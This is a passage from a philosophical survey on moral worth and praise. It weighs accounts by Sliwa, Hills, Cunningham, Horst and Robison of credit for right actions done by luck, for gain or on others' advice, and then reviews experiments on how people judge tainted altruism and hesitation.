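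We might also ask why Jean would refuse to steal a car. Perhaps she cares about the car's owner as well as her friend. But if she refuses because stealing would be wrong, then she is concerned with rightness, and Sliwa could say that this concern is what makes her reliable. Howard thinks this issue is central to the debate. He suggests that Jean might have only a second-order desire, a desire to *want* to do what is right, which would regulate her motives without being the reason she acts. He doesn't develop the suggestion in detail.

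### Right on the evidence

Howard's other argument is about what it means to call Jean's action right. An action is *objectively* right if it is right given all the facts, whether or not the agent knows them. It is *subjectively* right if it is right given the agent's information. Suppose a doctor treating a poisoned patient has evidence that the antidote is in bottle A, but it is in bottle B. Giving the patient A is subjectively right, and giving him B is objectively right. *Objectivists* think that our obligations don't depend on our information, and *perspectivists* think that they do.

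Howard argues that Jean does right by a fluke only in the objective sense. Either she has good enough reason to believe that giving the lift is right, or she doesn't.

1. Suppose she does. Her evidence that the lift is right includes the fact that it would spare her friend embarrassment, and this is also her reason for giving it. So it is no fluke that she does what her evidence supports.
2. Suppose she doesn't. Then giving the lift is not subjectively right, and there is no right action to give her credit for.

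If Howard is correct, Sliwa's argument from Jean works only for objectivists. He concludes that every argument for perspectivism also weakens this case for the rightness view.

The first step assumes too much, because Jean may *have* good evidence that the lift is right without being guided by all of it. Suppose she had read a message on her phone saying that her neighbour urgently needed to go to hospital. If she responds only to embarrassment, she would have driven her friend to work anyway, which would have been wrong even on her own evidence. Anna is like this when she tells her friend a painful truth without considering the pain. Howard avoids the problem by assuming that Jean is a good person who is sensitive to her evidence. She probably is, but then her sensitivity explains why she did right by more than luck, and the subjective sense of "right" only makes her task easier.

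The distinction could also help Sliwa. It is much easier to know what is right given your information than what is right given all the facts. John doesn't know that he is required to save the child, but he may well know that he should, given how things look to him. If moral worth requires only this knowledge, John's action can have it, and so can the nurse's. Peter's donation would also be right in this sense if his evidence was good, and he could deserve credit for the donation itself. Sliwa would lose her argument against Jean but have a much better answer to Isserow.

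She would have to be careful about what counts as the agent's information. If it includes even mistaken moral beliefs, then Hurka's conscientious helper does right when she helps the thief carry off the painting, because she thinks her duty to help people takes priority over property. That seems a good reason to count only the agent's evidence. Howard doesn't take a side on this.

### Taking someone's word for it

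Suppose Cara tests her rigged coin on a hundred moral questions she can answer for herself, and it is right every time. She would have good grounds for trusting it, and might even come to know what her duty was by tossing it. But she would still have no idea *why* the answers were right. Many people may be in a similar position when they rely on a wise friend's moral advice.

In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate, Hills (2013) uses the term *pure moral testimony* for cases where someone tells you that an action is right or wrong without giving reasons. She describes a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him that it was right. Unlike Kant's shopkeeper, he may have good motives. But Hills argues that his action has no moral worth, because he didn't choose it for the reasons that make it right. Sliwa would disagree, because she thinks that we can learn what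 is right from other people. If the shopkeeper knows what is right in this way and wants to do it because it is right, he meets both of her conditions.

According to Hills, the shopkeeper lacks *moral understanding*. To understand why an action is right, you have to grasp the reasons, which involves several abilities. You can follow somebody else's explanation and give one in your own words. You can work out from the reasons that the action is right, and you can identify the reasons when told that it is right. You can also do both in similar cases. Suppose that Greta, who always charges fair prices, tells her apprentice that it is right to charge children the same as everyone else. The next day a foreign sailor comes in who can't tell the coins apart. If the apprentice understands that overcharging children is wrong because it exploits their ignorance, he will know how to treat the sailor.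 If he has only taken Greta's word for it, he may need to ask her again.

This is close to Plato's idea that we tie down a true opinion by working out the reason why. Sliwa's kind of knowledge is easier to get, since the apprentice can have it as soon as a trustworthy person tells him the answer. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), she argues that moral understanding just is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow because it overlooks the importance of first-hand experience. A woman who was cheated by merchants as a child may see at once that the sailor needs protecting, even if she is bad at explaining why. Huck couldn't have explained why he should help Jim either.

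Markovits offers a different reply to Hills, which Hills reports. If a doctor tells you to take a medicine, you have a good reason to take it, even if you don't know how it works. Likewise, if a reliable adviser tells you that an action is right, that can be a good reason to do it, and you may then be doing the right thing for the right reason. Hills answers that the doctor still has expertise that the patient lacks, and that it isn't clear how Markovits can recognise the corresponding difference between a moral adviser and the person who follows the advice.

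Doing the right thing on someone else's word is different from understanding why it is right, but a person who does so can still deserve some credit. Hills discusses an example from Karen Jones about a man who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it except in blatant cases. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even though he couldn't see why. If he had acted on what they told him, he would not have fully understood what he was doing. But he would have trusted them because he cared about sexism and knew that his own judgement was poor, and that seems to deserve some praise.

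Hills may not need to deny this. Lorentzon quotes a later paper in which she calls morally worthy action "the best kind of action, the most praiseworthy and morally admirable". In that sense, an action can fall short of moral worth and still earn the agent some credit. Hills also accepts that people whose moral judgement is poor may do better to follow advice. Her view is well supported if she means only that the apprentice would deserve more credit if he understood what was wrong with overcharging children.

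How much credit he deserves without that understanding depends on why he listens to Greta. If he does what she says only because he is afraid of losing his job, he deserves none, and her good judgement makes him reliable just as an inspector would. But he may have asked her what to charge because he is new to the trade and doesn't want to cheat anybody. He would then be following her advice out of a concern of his own, and would deserve some credit for the fair price even if he couldn't yet explain why it was fair.

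## Does praise require that the right action show the agent's own skill or values?

Greta's obedient apprentice reliably charges fair prices, and so would Otto if he feared the inspector, but in both cases the reliability comes from somebody else. Some philosophers conclude that reliability matters to moral worth, as long as it comes from the agent's own skill, virtue or values.

Aristotle makes a similar point in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (II.4) when he addresses a puzzle about his claim that we become just by doing just actions. Anyone who does them would seem to be just already, as anyone who writes grammatically would seem to know grammar already. Aristotle answers that a person can write something grammatical by chance, or because someone else tells him what to write. He is a grammarian only if he does it from his own knowledge of grammar.

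For just actions, Aristotle asks for more than knowledge. A person does them in the way a just person would only if

1. he knows what he is doing,
2. he chooses the action, and chooses it for its own sake, and
3. he acts from a firm and unchanging character.

Aristotle thinks the conditions about choice and character don't apply to crafts, because a well-made shoe is good whatever the shoemaker wanted. Otto never meets the condition about choice. Lena often meets it, but her character isn't firm.

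If moral worth required a firm character, Lena would deserve no credit even on her good days. But Aristotle is describing how people act once they have a virtue. His answer to the puzzle requires that people can do just things before they are just, and he doesn't say that learners deserve no credit for doing so.

### Sosa's archer

The modern version of this idea comes from the theory of knowledge. Ernest Sosa, in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), says we can assess an archer's shot in three ways. It is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if the archer shoots skilfully, and *apt* if it hits the target because she shoots skilfully. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Ward (2023), in *Extending Credit*, describes a skilful shot that one gust of wind blows off course and another blows back, so that the archer hits the bullseye because of the second gust. Sosa thinks we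 know something when our belief is apt, meaning that we reached the truth through our own competence. Perhaps we likewise deserve moral credit when we do the right thing through our own competence.

It is hard to say what "because" means here. Suppose an angel brings the stray arrow back to the target because the archer is so skilful. She hits the bullseye because of her skill, but she doesn't hit it skilfully. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, meaning that the right sort of cause produces the right sort of effect through an abnormal series of events. According to Ward, cases like this led Sosa to change his account. He now says that a success must *manifest* the archer's skill, and he doesn't try to define manifesting in simpler terms.

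Suppose a shopkeeper, Lena, misreads an invoice and thinks the fair price for a bag of coffee is four marks instead of three. A child gives her five marks. She is so anxious not to cheat him that her hand shakes, and she drops two one-mark coins into his palm instead of one. So the child pays the fair price because Lena wanted to be fair. She may deserve credit for trying, but she deserves none for charging the right price, because her concern for fairness made her hand shake and didn't guide her to the right amount.

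Ward proposes that we compare what happened with how the skill normally works. A skilled archer is reliable because she judges the distance, picks an angle and releases the arrow steadily, so that it flies roughly as she expected. The arrow that the angel rescued didn't reach the bullseye in this way. Similarly, Lena's concern for fairness normally helps her customers by making her check what she paid for the coffee and notice who doesn't know the price, not by making her drop coins.

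We have to decide how much detail to include when describing the normal route. If the description is only "she shoots and the arrow hits", it also fits the angel's arrow. If it includes every small change in the wind, no two arrows follow the same route. Ward wants the most informative description that still covers all the circumstances in which the archer is reliable. That is sensible, but Ward admits that we still need to know which circumstances those are.

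### Knowing how to respond to reasons

Several philosophers have used the comparison with skill to improve the right-making view. Lord (2017), in *On The Intellectual Conditions for Responsibility*, agrees that people deserve credit when they act for the right reasons. Some defenders add that these people must use, or at least be able to use, normative concepts such as the concept of a reason. Lord thinks this demands too much intellectually, and he explains acting for the right reasons by know-how instead. Howard takes the same approach when he compares Jean with a skilful footballer, and in *One Desire Too Many* he argues that a desire to do right as such is not part of virtue.

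Cunningham (2021), in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, uses an example to argue that acting for the right reason isn't enough to deserve credit. Lucy has promised her partner that she will take their children to school, but she also has a work meeting that she could easily miss. She takes the children because she promised to, and her promise is what makes this right. But she thinks that even a minor meeting matters more than a promise to her family, unless keeping the promise would also make her happy. This morning it would, because she rarely gets to spend time with her children. Cunningham thinks that Lucy deserves no credit, since she understands promises so badly that she keeps this one more or less by accident.

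On his *Know How View*, an action has moral worth if the agent acts for the reasons that make it right and, in doing so, exercises her knowledge of how to respond to reasons of that kind. A person might know how to respond to promises but not to other people's need for help. The agent needn't be an expert to have this knowledge, just as someone can know how to ride a bicycle and still fall off on rough ground.

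She needn't believe she is acting rightly either. Cunningham imagines Johan, who paints exquisite portraits but is convinced that only pictures of nature can be beautiful. Johan deserves credit for painting beautiful portraits, though he would deny that he has ever painted one. Huck Finn could likewise deserve credit without thinking he is doing right, but Cunningham adds that Huck would have to see the fact that Jim is a person as a stronger reason than Miss Watson's claim to own him.

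Cunningham's verdict on Lucy is rather harsh. He admits that she really values keeping her promises and that this is a good value. He considers giving her a little credit but refuses, because he thinks someone who does right by accident deserves none. But people can be more or less confused about promises. It would be strange if someone slightly less confused than Lucy deserved credit for the school run while Lucy deserved nothing.

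### Does know-how bring reliability back in?

One objection to the Know How View is that knowing how to respond to promises may just be a disposition to respond to them correctly most of the time. The view would then be a reliability theory. Cunningham finds such a theory in the work of Susanne Mantel, who thinks that we act for a good reason when we use our competences to recognise the reason, be moved by it and carry out the action. Cunningham suggests that a reliability theory of this kind should count a disposition as reliable if it could not easily lead us to respond incorrectly.

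He then describes a case in which a reliable disposition isn't enough. Daisy hears her housemate John cry out in pain and goes upstairs to help him. John is a masochist who is enjoying himself and doesn't need help. Tom, another housemate, knows this and hears her coming. He thinks it would be funny to make her right, so he shoots John with a pellet gun, and John now does need help.

Daisy does the right thing, apparently for the right reason, and she generally responds well to other people's pain. We can even suppose that Tom is always at home and always plays this sort of trick, so that she could not easily have been wrong. But it still seems to be luck that John needed her help, and Cunningham thinks she deserves no credit for doing the right thing.

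Cunningham answers that someone exercises her knowledge of how to do something only if she succeeds in doing it, a condition he calls the *Success Constraint*. A pianist who makes so many mistakes that she hasn't really played the fugue may still know how to play it, but she has only tried to exercise that knowledge. A reliable disposition, by contrast, can operate and still fail. Cunningham can therefore distinguish his view from a reliability theory, and he says that Tom's interference prevented Daisy from exercising her know-how.

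But the Success Constraint doesn't establish this by itself. It rules out exercising know-how without succeeding, and Daisy did respond correctly in the end. We need another reason to think that her know-how wasn't responsible, which may be that she set off before John needed help. She was making a mistake at that point, so by the Success Constraint she can't have been exercising her know-how. It is hard to believe that Tom's shot turned the rest of her walk upstairs into an exercise of it. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on how she came to do the right thing, as our verdict on the archer and the angel does.

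*Having* know-how probably requires some reliability, since we wouldn't say that someone knew how to respond to promises if she nearly always misjudged them. Cunningham can accept this and still say that credit depends on *using* know-how.

### Is morality like chess?

Horst (2023), in *Moral Worth and Skillful Action*, thinks the comparison with pianists and footballers is mistaken. He describes Jenny, a professional chess player who plays a flawless tournament only because she wants to impress Magnus. If Magnus stopped watching, she would stop looking for the right moves. She still plays superbly and deserves credit for it. Benny has recently been doing the right thing, but only to impress a woman who he believes admires right actions. He would stop if he lost interest in her or found out that she preferred wicked men. Unlike Jenny, Benny seems to deserve no moral credit for what he does.

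Horst uses the two cases to argue as follows.

1. Someone can succeed through skill even if she responds to the relevant reasons only because of some further motive, as Jenny does.
2. If moral credit were a special case of credit for skilful success, a person with such a motive could deserve moral credit too.
3. But someone who responds to moral reasons only because of a further motive deserves no moral credit.
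4. So moral credit is not a special case of credit for skilful success.

Horst finds the same difference in how we regard deliberate mistakes. A chess player who loses to her young grandson on purpose is no less skilled for it. But if you walk past someone in urgent need when you could easily help and have no good reason not to, you can't defend your kindness by saying you did it on purpose. Horst takes this contrast from Philippa Foot, who found it in Aristotle.

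A defender of the skill view could say that moral skill earns credit only when the agent uses it for its own sake. Horst replies that nothing about skill supports this restriction. Plumbers usually fix leaks for the money, and they deserve no less credit for their work. One could also say that Benny isn't really responding to moral reasons at all. Horst agrees, but points out that in this sense Jenny isn't really responding to the reasons for her chess moves either, so anyone who makes this objection has given up chess as the model.

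Otto could easily be as good at working out fair prices as Jenny is at chess, especially if watchful parents gave him an incentive. So Horst is right that skill alone doesn't earn moral credit. Cunningham would agree, since he also requires a morally good motive. But he sometimes writes as though know-how could replace that motive. In one of his examples, Steve hears a neighbour cry for help and checks on her only because he wants to be seen doing the right thing. Cunningham says that Steve isn't exercising his knowledge of how to respond to people in need. If this knowledge is anything like Jenny's, Steve may well be exercising it, and the only thing wrong with his action is his motive.

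Horst proposes that moral credit requires *virtue*, a disposition to respond correctly to what makes actions right without needing a separate motive for doing so. He doesn't think virtue has to be more reliable than skill. A chess player might love winning so much that she always plays the right move when she can find it, but she would still be playing it to win.

It isn't clear what counts as a separate motive. Isserow's Schmuck Finn, who feels contempt for Jim, helps him only because he wants to do what is right. If that is a separate motive, Horst has to deny Schmuck credit, which many people will think is too severe. If it isn't, Horst has to explain how it differs from wanting to impress someone. The obvious explanation is that wanting to do right is a morally good motive and wanting to impress someone isn't. But then credit depends on which motive the agent has, not on whether she needs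 a separate one.

### Reliability that comes from the agent's values

Reliability has a larger role in the theory that Robison, in *Moral Worth and Consciousness*, defends. He thinks that an action has moral worth only if it is no accident that it is right and we can attribute this to the agent. On his *Value-Secured Reliability Theory*, the agent must be reliable, and what she values must be the source of her reliability. She has what Robison calls a "value-secured reliable tie to the right" to the extent that

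1. she is reliably disposed to do the right thing in situations like the one she is in, and
2. her values explain why she is reliable, because they shape what she notices and how she responds to it.

An agent could have this tie and still do something for an unrelated reason. Robison therefore requires the tie to explain the particular action. It does so to the extent that

1. she is aware of what she acts on because her values make her reliably notice the kind of information that leads her to act rightly, and
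2. she decides as she does because, given her values, she reliably does the right thing when she has information of that kind.

The reliability requirement is meant to rule out lucky successes. The requirement that the agent's values explain her reliability is meant to rule out reliability from another source, such as a god who keeps adjusting the world so that she never does wrong. Moral worth comes in degrees. An action has more of it if the agent is more reliable, if her values explain more of her reliability, or if the connection between her values and her reliability explains more of what she did.

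Robison uses a gangster story to show why reliability matters. Soprano has promised Baritone to kill Tenor. He is aware that keeping promises is good, killing is wrong, and loyalty is a virtue, and he knows that Tenor has been loyal to him. With all this in mind, he spares Tenor. But if Tenor had not been loyal, Soprano would have killed him without hesitation. Robison concludes that sparing Tenor has no moral worth, and would have none even if Soprano were aware that it was right.

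Roscoe, by contrast, is a very good listener. He wants people to feel heard and doesn't want to make them uncomfortable, so he notices small changes in their faces and voices and knows when to wait. When Nina frowns because she wants to add something, he pauses and lets her speak. He doesn't realise he does this. Robison thinks the pause has moral worth because Roscoe's values make him reliably good at choosing these moments.

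Roscoe may not be aware that Nina wants to add something. He only has to notice the frown. Robison thinks it would be unreasonable to require awareness of everything that makes an action right, because the full list is too long for anyone to keep in mind. For example, looking after a sick child is right partly because she is vulnerable and you can help her. But it wouldn't be right to stay with her if you saw two other children drowning in the pond outside, so the full explanation has to mention that nothing of this sort is happening. Robison takes the idea of reliability that belongs to the agent from Sosa, but he reads Sosa as requiring the agent to be aware of that reliability. Robison doesn't require this awareness, which Roscoe lacks.

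This is an attractive account of habits such as Ida's one-price policy. Robison can explain why she deserves some credit for an ordinary sale if her concern for fairness still shapes what she notices, for instance by making her look twice when a child holds out too many coins.

### What separates Otto from Roscoe?

Otto is a problem for the theory because his own values seem to lead him to act rightly. In the busiest town, he is perfectly reliable because he values profit.

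Robison considers the reply that Kant's shopkeeper isn't really reliable, because he would cheat people if it paid. Robison rejects this reply because people can deserve credit in one part of their lives and have blind spots in another. For example, a professor who is callous towards her family can still deserve credit for treating everyone in her department well. So Robison allows that the shopkeeper may be reliably tied to doing what is right, but denies that this tie explains why he treats his customers fairly. When the shopkeeper gives a child the right change, the better explanation is that he is reliably tied to making as much money as possible, and once we know this, we don't need to mention a tie to the right.

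We can also explain Roscoe's pause by his wanting people to feel heard, without mentioning rightness. Robison thinks this supports the moral explanation instead of replacing it. Making people feel heard matters morally, so someone who reliably tries to do it is, to that extent, reliably trying to do something that makes actions right.

This gives the correct verdict on both men. Roscoe deserves credit and Otto doesn't because only Roscoe values something that matters morally. Reliability doesn't explain the difference, since both men reliably do the right thing because of what they value.

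Ward notices the same problem with defining virtue as a reliable disposition to succeed. On that definition, a shopkeeper would have moral virtue if his other desires always happened to favour doing right. On Ward's alternative, virtues are the traits that help people overcome the usual difficulties of an activity. Ward imagines a soldier who is too afraid of dying to fight. His officer gives him water and says it is a potion that will keep him alive. The soldier drinks it and captures an enemy bunker. He is as reliable as comrades who know they may die, but he deserves less credit because his false belief means he doesn't have to face up to the danger.

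A common difficulty in doing right is that people don't care enough about it when doing wrong would suit them better. Caring about morality for its own sake helps them overcome this, so Ward counts it as a virtue. Otto never overcomes the difficulty, and he never has to face it while he stays in the busiest town.

But Ward asks people to overcome only the difficulties likely to make people fail in their circumstances. In the busiest town, nobody is likely to overcharge a child out of greed, since it would lose them money. Working out the fair price may be the only difficulty left, and Otto is very good at that. Ward says the account needs more work before it covers moral worth. To deny Otto credit, it would have to require moral concern even where nothing tests that concern.

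### Does reliability add anything to good values?

We can test this by changing how reliable someone is while keeping their values the same, and vice versa. Suppose Tenor is so loyal that he would never betray anyone. Soprano would then spare him in every situation that could easily have arisen. This would make Soprano much more reliable, but he would hardly deserve more credit, because he would still be sparing Tenor for his loyalty, with little regard for Tenor's life.

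Suppose that Soprano goes to Tenor's house to kill him, sees him laying the table for dinner, and can't go through with it because it strikes him that he is about to end a man's life. An hour later, after a few drinks, he would have shot Tenor without thinking about it. This Soprano is less reliable than the one whose Tenor is perfectly loyal, but he seems to deserve more credit. The problem with Robison's original Soprano, then, is what he cares about. His readiness to kill a disloyal man matters because it is evidence of what he cares about.

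Good values aren't always enough, though. Suppose Clara wants people to feel heard as much as Roscoe does, but she can't read faces. She has heard that good listeners pause, so she pauses every few minutes, and one pause happens to come just when Nina wants to speak. Clara acted on her good values and paused at the right moment, but she deserves no credit for the timing because it was luck. To deserve that credit, she would need some ability to tell when people want to speak.

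If Clara notices Nina's frown, understands it and waits, she deserves credit for waiting, even if she has missed every other frown that evening. She must have recognised what the frown meant, not just guessed correctly, and perhaps nobody can recognise a frown without being able to recognise at least a few others like it. Reliability matters a little, because it helps to distinguish recognising what to do from guessing. But Roscoe doesn't deserve more credit for his pause than Clara does for hers just because he reads many more faces correctly.

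### One fair sale

Bruno, another merchant, has been overcharging children for twenty years. One afternoon a girl empties her purse onto the counter and asks him to take what the coffee costs. He realizes that she trusts him. He takes three marks, the fair price, because he doesn't want to take advantage of her. The next day he goes back to cheating.

Bruno hasn't acted from a firm and unchanging character, so on Aristotle's account he hasn't acted as a just man would. That seems true, but we can still give him credit for the sale.

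Bruno may have known all along how to treat a customer who trusts him but not bothered to do it. Horst says something similar about the footballer Diego Maradona, who was extremely skilled but notoriously erratic in his commitment to the sport's demands. On the Know How View, Cunningham can still give Bruno credit if he used what he knew this time for the girl's sake, however seldom he does so.

Horst compares people who act out of character to bad chess players. A bad player who finds the right move only when it is obvious can still deserve credit, because she has a little skill. Horst thinks a selfish person may likewise have a little virtue that usually has no effect because he cares so much more about himself. This may well be true of Bruno. But if one good sale is enough to show that he has a little virtue, "virtue" means hardly more than being able to be moved by what makes an action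 right. Horst's view is then much closer to Arpaly's than it first appears, and it keeps almost nothing of Aristotle's idea that virtue is a firm character.

Bruno is more of a problem for Robison. The theory requires him to be reliably disposed to do the right thing in situations like this one. He is very unreliable if those situations are sales to children, but he may be quite reliable if they are sales to children who openly put their trust in him. Robison needs to allow fairly narrow situations, or the professor would lose credit for how she treats her colleagues. He leaves open how to draw the boundaries, but if we draw them narrowly enough, Soprano is reliable too, since he can be counted on to spare people who have been loyal to him.

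Robison therefore needs boundaries narrow enough to include Bruno and wide enough to exclude Soprano. The easiest way to find them is to ask what moved each man. Overcharging the girl would have been wrong in large part because her trust left her at Bruno's mercy. Killing Tenor would have been wrong whether or not he was loyal. But if we have to know this before we can draw the boundaries, we can already tell which man deserves credit without asking how reliable either is.

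Robison's theory allows for degrees of credit, so he could reply that Bruno deserves a very small amount. That would be fair if the girl's trust had barely moved him. But her whole purse was on the counter, and he could have taken all of it without her knowing. If her trust was enough to make him leave the rest, it is hard to see why his treatment of other children should reduce the credit he deserves for that.

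## Do people in experiments withhold praise for good deeds done for gain or by luck?

The arguments about Otto, Lena and Bruno depend on judgments about who deserves credit, and philosophers usually assume that most readers will share their judgments. Psychologists have tested some similar ones. In a typical experiment, participants read a short story about someone who does a good deed, then rate the person or the deed on a numbered scale. Several of the stories below are about people who do good only because they gain by it, though none are about fair prices.

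### Doing good for gain

*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) found that people sometimes think worse of someone who does good for selfish reasons than of someone who is merely selfish. In the first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. The man did a good job in both stories. Participants rated his morality at 4.75 on a 9-point scale when he volunteered at the shelter and 5.62 when he volunteered at the coffee shop.

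A third group read both stories. They rated the man as about equally moral in each (5.11 and 5.33) and thought he did more good at the shelter. So people don't seem to endorse the lower rating once they can compare the two cases.

In another experiment, 145 adults rated Frank Mulberry, who owns a chain of department stores and wants more customers. He spends millions either on a charitable donation that will bring good publicity or on advertising. Participants rated him 5.70 when he donated and 6.34 when he advertised. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the experiment with 501 Americans, using methods and analysis fixed in advance, and found a much larger difference, 5.28 for donating against 6.76 for advertising.

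Some participants also acted on their disapproval in a hypothetical choice. Newman and Cain asked 93 people to choose between a fundraiser who took 5 per cent of the proceeds and a cheaper one who raised less. Those who imagined running a charity were willing to give up $173,470 on average to avoid hiring the first fundraiser, compared with $59,090 for those who imagined running a corporation. Alcala and colleagues replicated this experiment too.

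Kant judges the merchant less harshly than this, since he doesn't rank him below a merchant who benefits nobody. Newman and Cain's last experiment produced a result closer to Kant's view. In it, 206 adults read about the clothing company Gap, which had promised half its profits from certain products to the fight against infectious disease. Participants who read only about the donation rated the company's morality at 7.12. Those who also read that Gap kept the other half rated it at 5.93, almost the same as those who read nothing about the campaign (5.86). Mentioning the profit removed nearly all the credit for the donation, but it didn't lower the company's rating below that baseline.

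### Is the problem the gain or the pretence?

The man at the homeless shelter is selfish, but he also lets people think he enjoys volunteering. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, argues that people rate him so low because he gives this misleading impression. According to his theory, we reserve praise, trust and status for people who make a sacrifice to do good. We treat a good deed as a claim to these rewards, so a person who profits from it seems to be cheating unless he makes his motive clear.

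Hafenbrädl tested the theory in six experiments with 4,732 people in all. The first had 798 participants and reproduced the original result, with ratings of 4.63 at the shelter and 5.33 at the coffee shop. But when the man told the woman at his interview that he was there only because he wanted to date her, the ratings were 5.07 and 5.09.

Another of the experiments resembles Kant's example more closely. Its 601 participants read about Tom, a resort owner who cares only about making money. He cleans up a polluted beach because his guests demand it, which also helps local people and wildlife. Participants rated him at 6.53 when he advertised the clean-up and 6.98 when he kept quiet about it. The second rating was not significantly different from the 7.15 he got for modernising the resort's kitchen and pool instead.

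Tom's quiet clean-up seems to have earned him no credit, as Kant would expect. But in an earlier version with 215 participants, Tom scored 7.56 for a quiet clean-up and only 5.86 for quietly building a road to his resort. The clean-up was larger in that version, and the road helped only his staff and guests. People may have given Tom some credit for the benefits themselves, whatever his motive.

Kant's merchant needn't deceive anyone. His customers presumably know that shops want their business, and he doesn't claim to love children. People would therefore probably think better of him than the lowest ratings in these studies suggest. Customers might still give him no credit for his prices, but they might not resent him either.

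People also distinguish between kinds of gain. Hafenbrädl had 401 participants in a laboratory in Spain read eight stories about good deeds, such as giving blood or returning a lost wallet, each with a different motive or none. They rated people who wanted to be praised, liked or trusted, or to gain status, about 1.4 points lower than people who had only bought some novels or gone for a hike. Someone who did good because it would make him feel very good scored higher than the hiker, and someone who wanted to think of himself as highly moral scored about the same as the hiker. Both motives scored well below wanting to help people in need.

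The experiment doesn't tell us whether people would admire Kant's dutiful man more than his cheerful helper, because none of the stories gave a sense of duty as the motive. Nor does it show that people would give the cheerful helper only some credit. On Korsgaard's reading, he has no ulterior purpose, so he may have more in common with the person who simply wants to help.

Participants may suspect a selfish motive even when the story doesn't mention one. Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2022), in *Virtue Discounting*, report that people see good deeds as less virtuous when others can observe them. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a suspicion that the person wants a good reputation. A shopkeeper who displays his fixed prices in the window might therefore get less credit, even if he acts from duty.

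### Lucky results and sudden impulses

There is less evidence about luck. Lena once gave a child the right change only because her hand shook, and she seemed to deserve no credit for the amount. Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, studied similar accidents, such as a gunman whose hand slips but whose bullet ricochets off a rock and hits his target. People were more willing to call such a result intentional when the act was immoral than when it was morally neutral. This suggests that moral disapproval affects how people judge such accidents, but the comparison doesn't include good deeds like Lena's.

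*Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026), a review of research on moral judgment, concludes that praise usually depends less on intention than blame does. People blame someone much less for a harm if it was beyond her control, but they don't reduce their praise for a benefit in the same way. If that is true of luck in general, ordinary people may be more generous with praise than philosophers who accept the non-accidentality condition.

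But the evidence Kupfer cites for this, a 2003 study by David Pizarro and colleagues, seems to be about impulses rather than lucky results. Faraci and Shoemaker describe its stories in *Good Selves, True Selves*. In one pair, a man smashes a car window in a rage and another does it calmly. In the other, a man gives a homeless person his coat because sympathy overwhelms him, and another does it after calm deliberation. Participants blamed the enraged man less than the calm one, but they praised both givers equally. The sympathetic giver didn't plan his generosity, but he meant to give away his coat, so he is much more like Kant's cheerful helper than like Lena with her dropped coins. Kant would have expected people to esteem the two givers differently.

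Joshua Knobe's experiments on side effects come closer to accidental rightness. In them, the head of a company adopts a policy without caring how it will affect the environment. As Faraci and Shoemaker explain, people tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally if the policy does harm, but not that he helped it intentionally if the policy helps. Otto's customers might likewise deny that he is intentionally fair to them, even though he sets every price on purpose. But participants were asked about intention, and people can deny that someone meant to help and still give him a little praise.

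Philosophers widely agree that praise requires intent, but some experiments have found that people don't always follow this rule. To explain this, *Moral Bookkeeping*, by Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers, proposes that people evaluate the parts of a case separately and then combine the results. Someone judging this way could give Otto no credit for his motive but some for his prices, and the total would look like partial credit.

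### Hesitation and acting out of character

Fearnley thinks Kirke, who hesitates before giving away his bonus, deserves no more credit than Lola, who gives hers away at once. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, tested how people judge such hesitation. They told 119 participants about two men who each find a wallet full of cash, one of whom decides quickly what to do and the other only after long deliberation. Participants thought the quick one had better moral character if both men handed in the wallet, and worse if both kept it.

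In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a poor mother whose rich employer offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt her son. She suspects his intentions. She takes either three seconds or three days to decide. Participants judged her much more harshly for accepting quickly than for accepting slowly. When she refused, they judged her slightly more favorably for deciding quickly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

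People seem to treat how quickly someone decides as evidence of what they want. When Pamela refused at once, participants thought her wish to protect her child was much stronger than her wish for money, and when she took three days they thought the difference was smaller. Isserow thinks we use counterfactuals in the same way, to learn about the motives a person actually had. But the questions were about moral principles and standards, so they measured something closer to virtue than to moral worth. A participant could think better of Lola than of Kirke and still give both the same credit for the donation.

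In *Huck vs. JoJo*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2014) asked directly about praise, using a modern character modelled on Huck Finn. Tom is a racist who believes he has a moral obligation to humiliate people who aren't white. He sees a black man trip and fall. Usually he would spit on the man, but this time he goes against his moral beliefs and helps him up. In one version, Tom learned these beliefs growing up on an isolated island. In the other, he grew up learning to respect everyone equally and became a racist as an adult.

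Participants rated Tom's praiseworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7. The 83 who read that he grew up on the island with false moral beliefs gave him an average of 5.40, and the 85 who read the other version gave him 4.28. Other participants rated how much Tom deserved blame when he did spit on the man, and the island upbringing lowered that average from 6.68 to 5.40.

A second study with 307 people found the same difference between praise and blame, though the praise ratings were closer together, at 4.9 and 4.3. Shoemaker (Oxford University Press, 2015) reports that every study has found this difference, but that only some found that moral ignorance makes a person *more* praiseworthy.

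These results are evidence that ordinary people, unlike Sliwa, don't require moral knowledge for praise. Both versions of Tom do the right thing against their own moral beliefs, and both get praise ratings well above the minimum. But the story doesn't explain why Tom helps. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people admire him because his upbringing made it hard for him to see what was right. If participants assume that he briefly sees it, they may be crediting him with the tacit judgment that Singh attributes to Huck.

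Tom is also about as unreliable as Bruno, the merchant who treats one girl fairly after twenty years of cheating children. Participants still gave Tom considerable credit for one good deed. Nobody rated a man who always helps people up, so we can't tell whether Tom lost any credit because of what he usually does.

### Can ratings decide who deserves credit?

Singh's argument about the perfectly reliable shopkeeper depends on our agreeing that he deserves no praise. A survey could show how many people agree, but it should report more than an average, because a middling score could mean that everyone is lukewarm or that people are sharply divided. In Hafenbrädl's Spanish experiment, 76 per cent of participants gave people who did good for social rewards a lower average rating than people who did nothing especially good.

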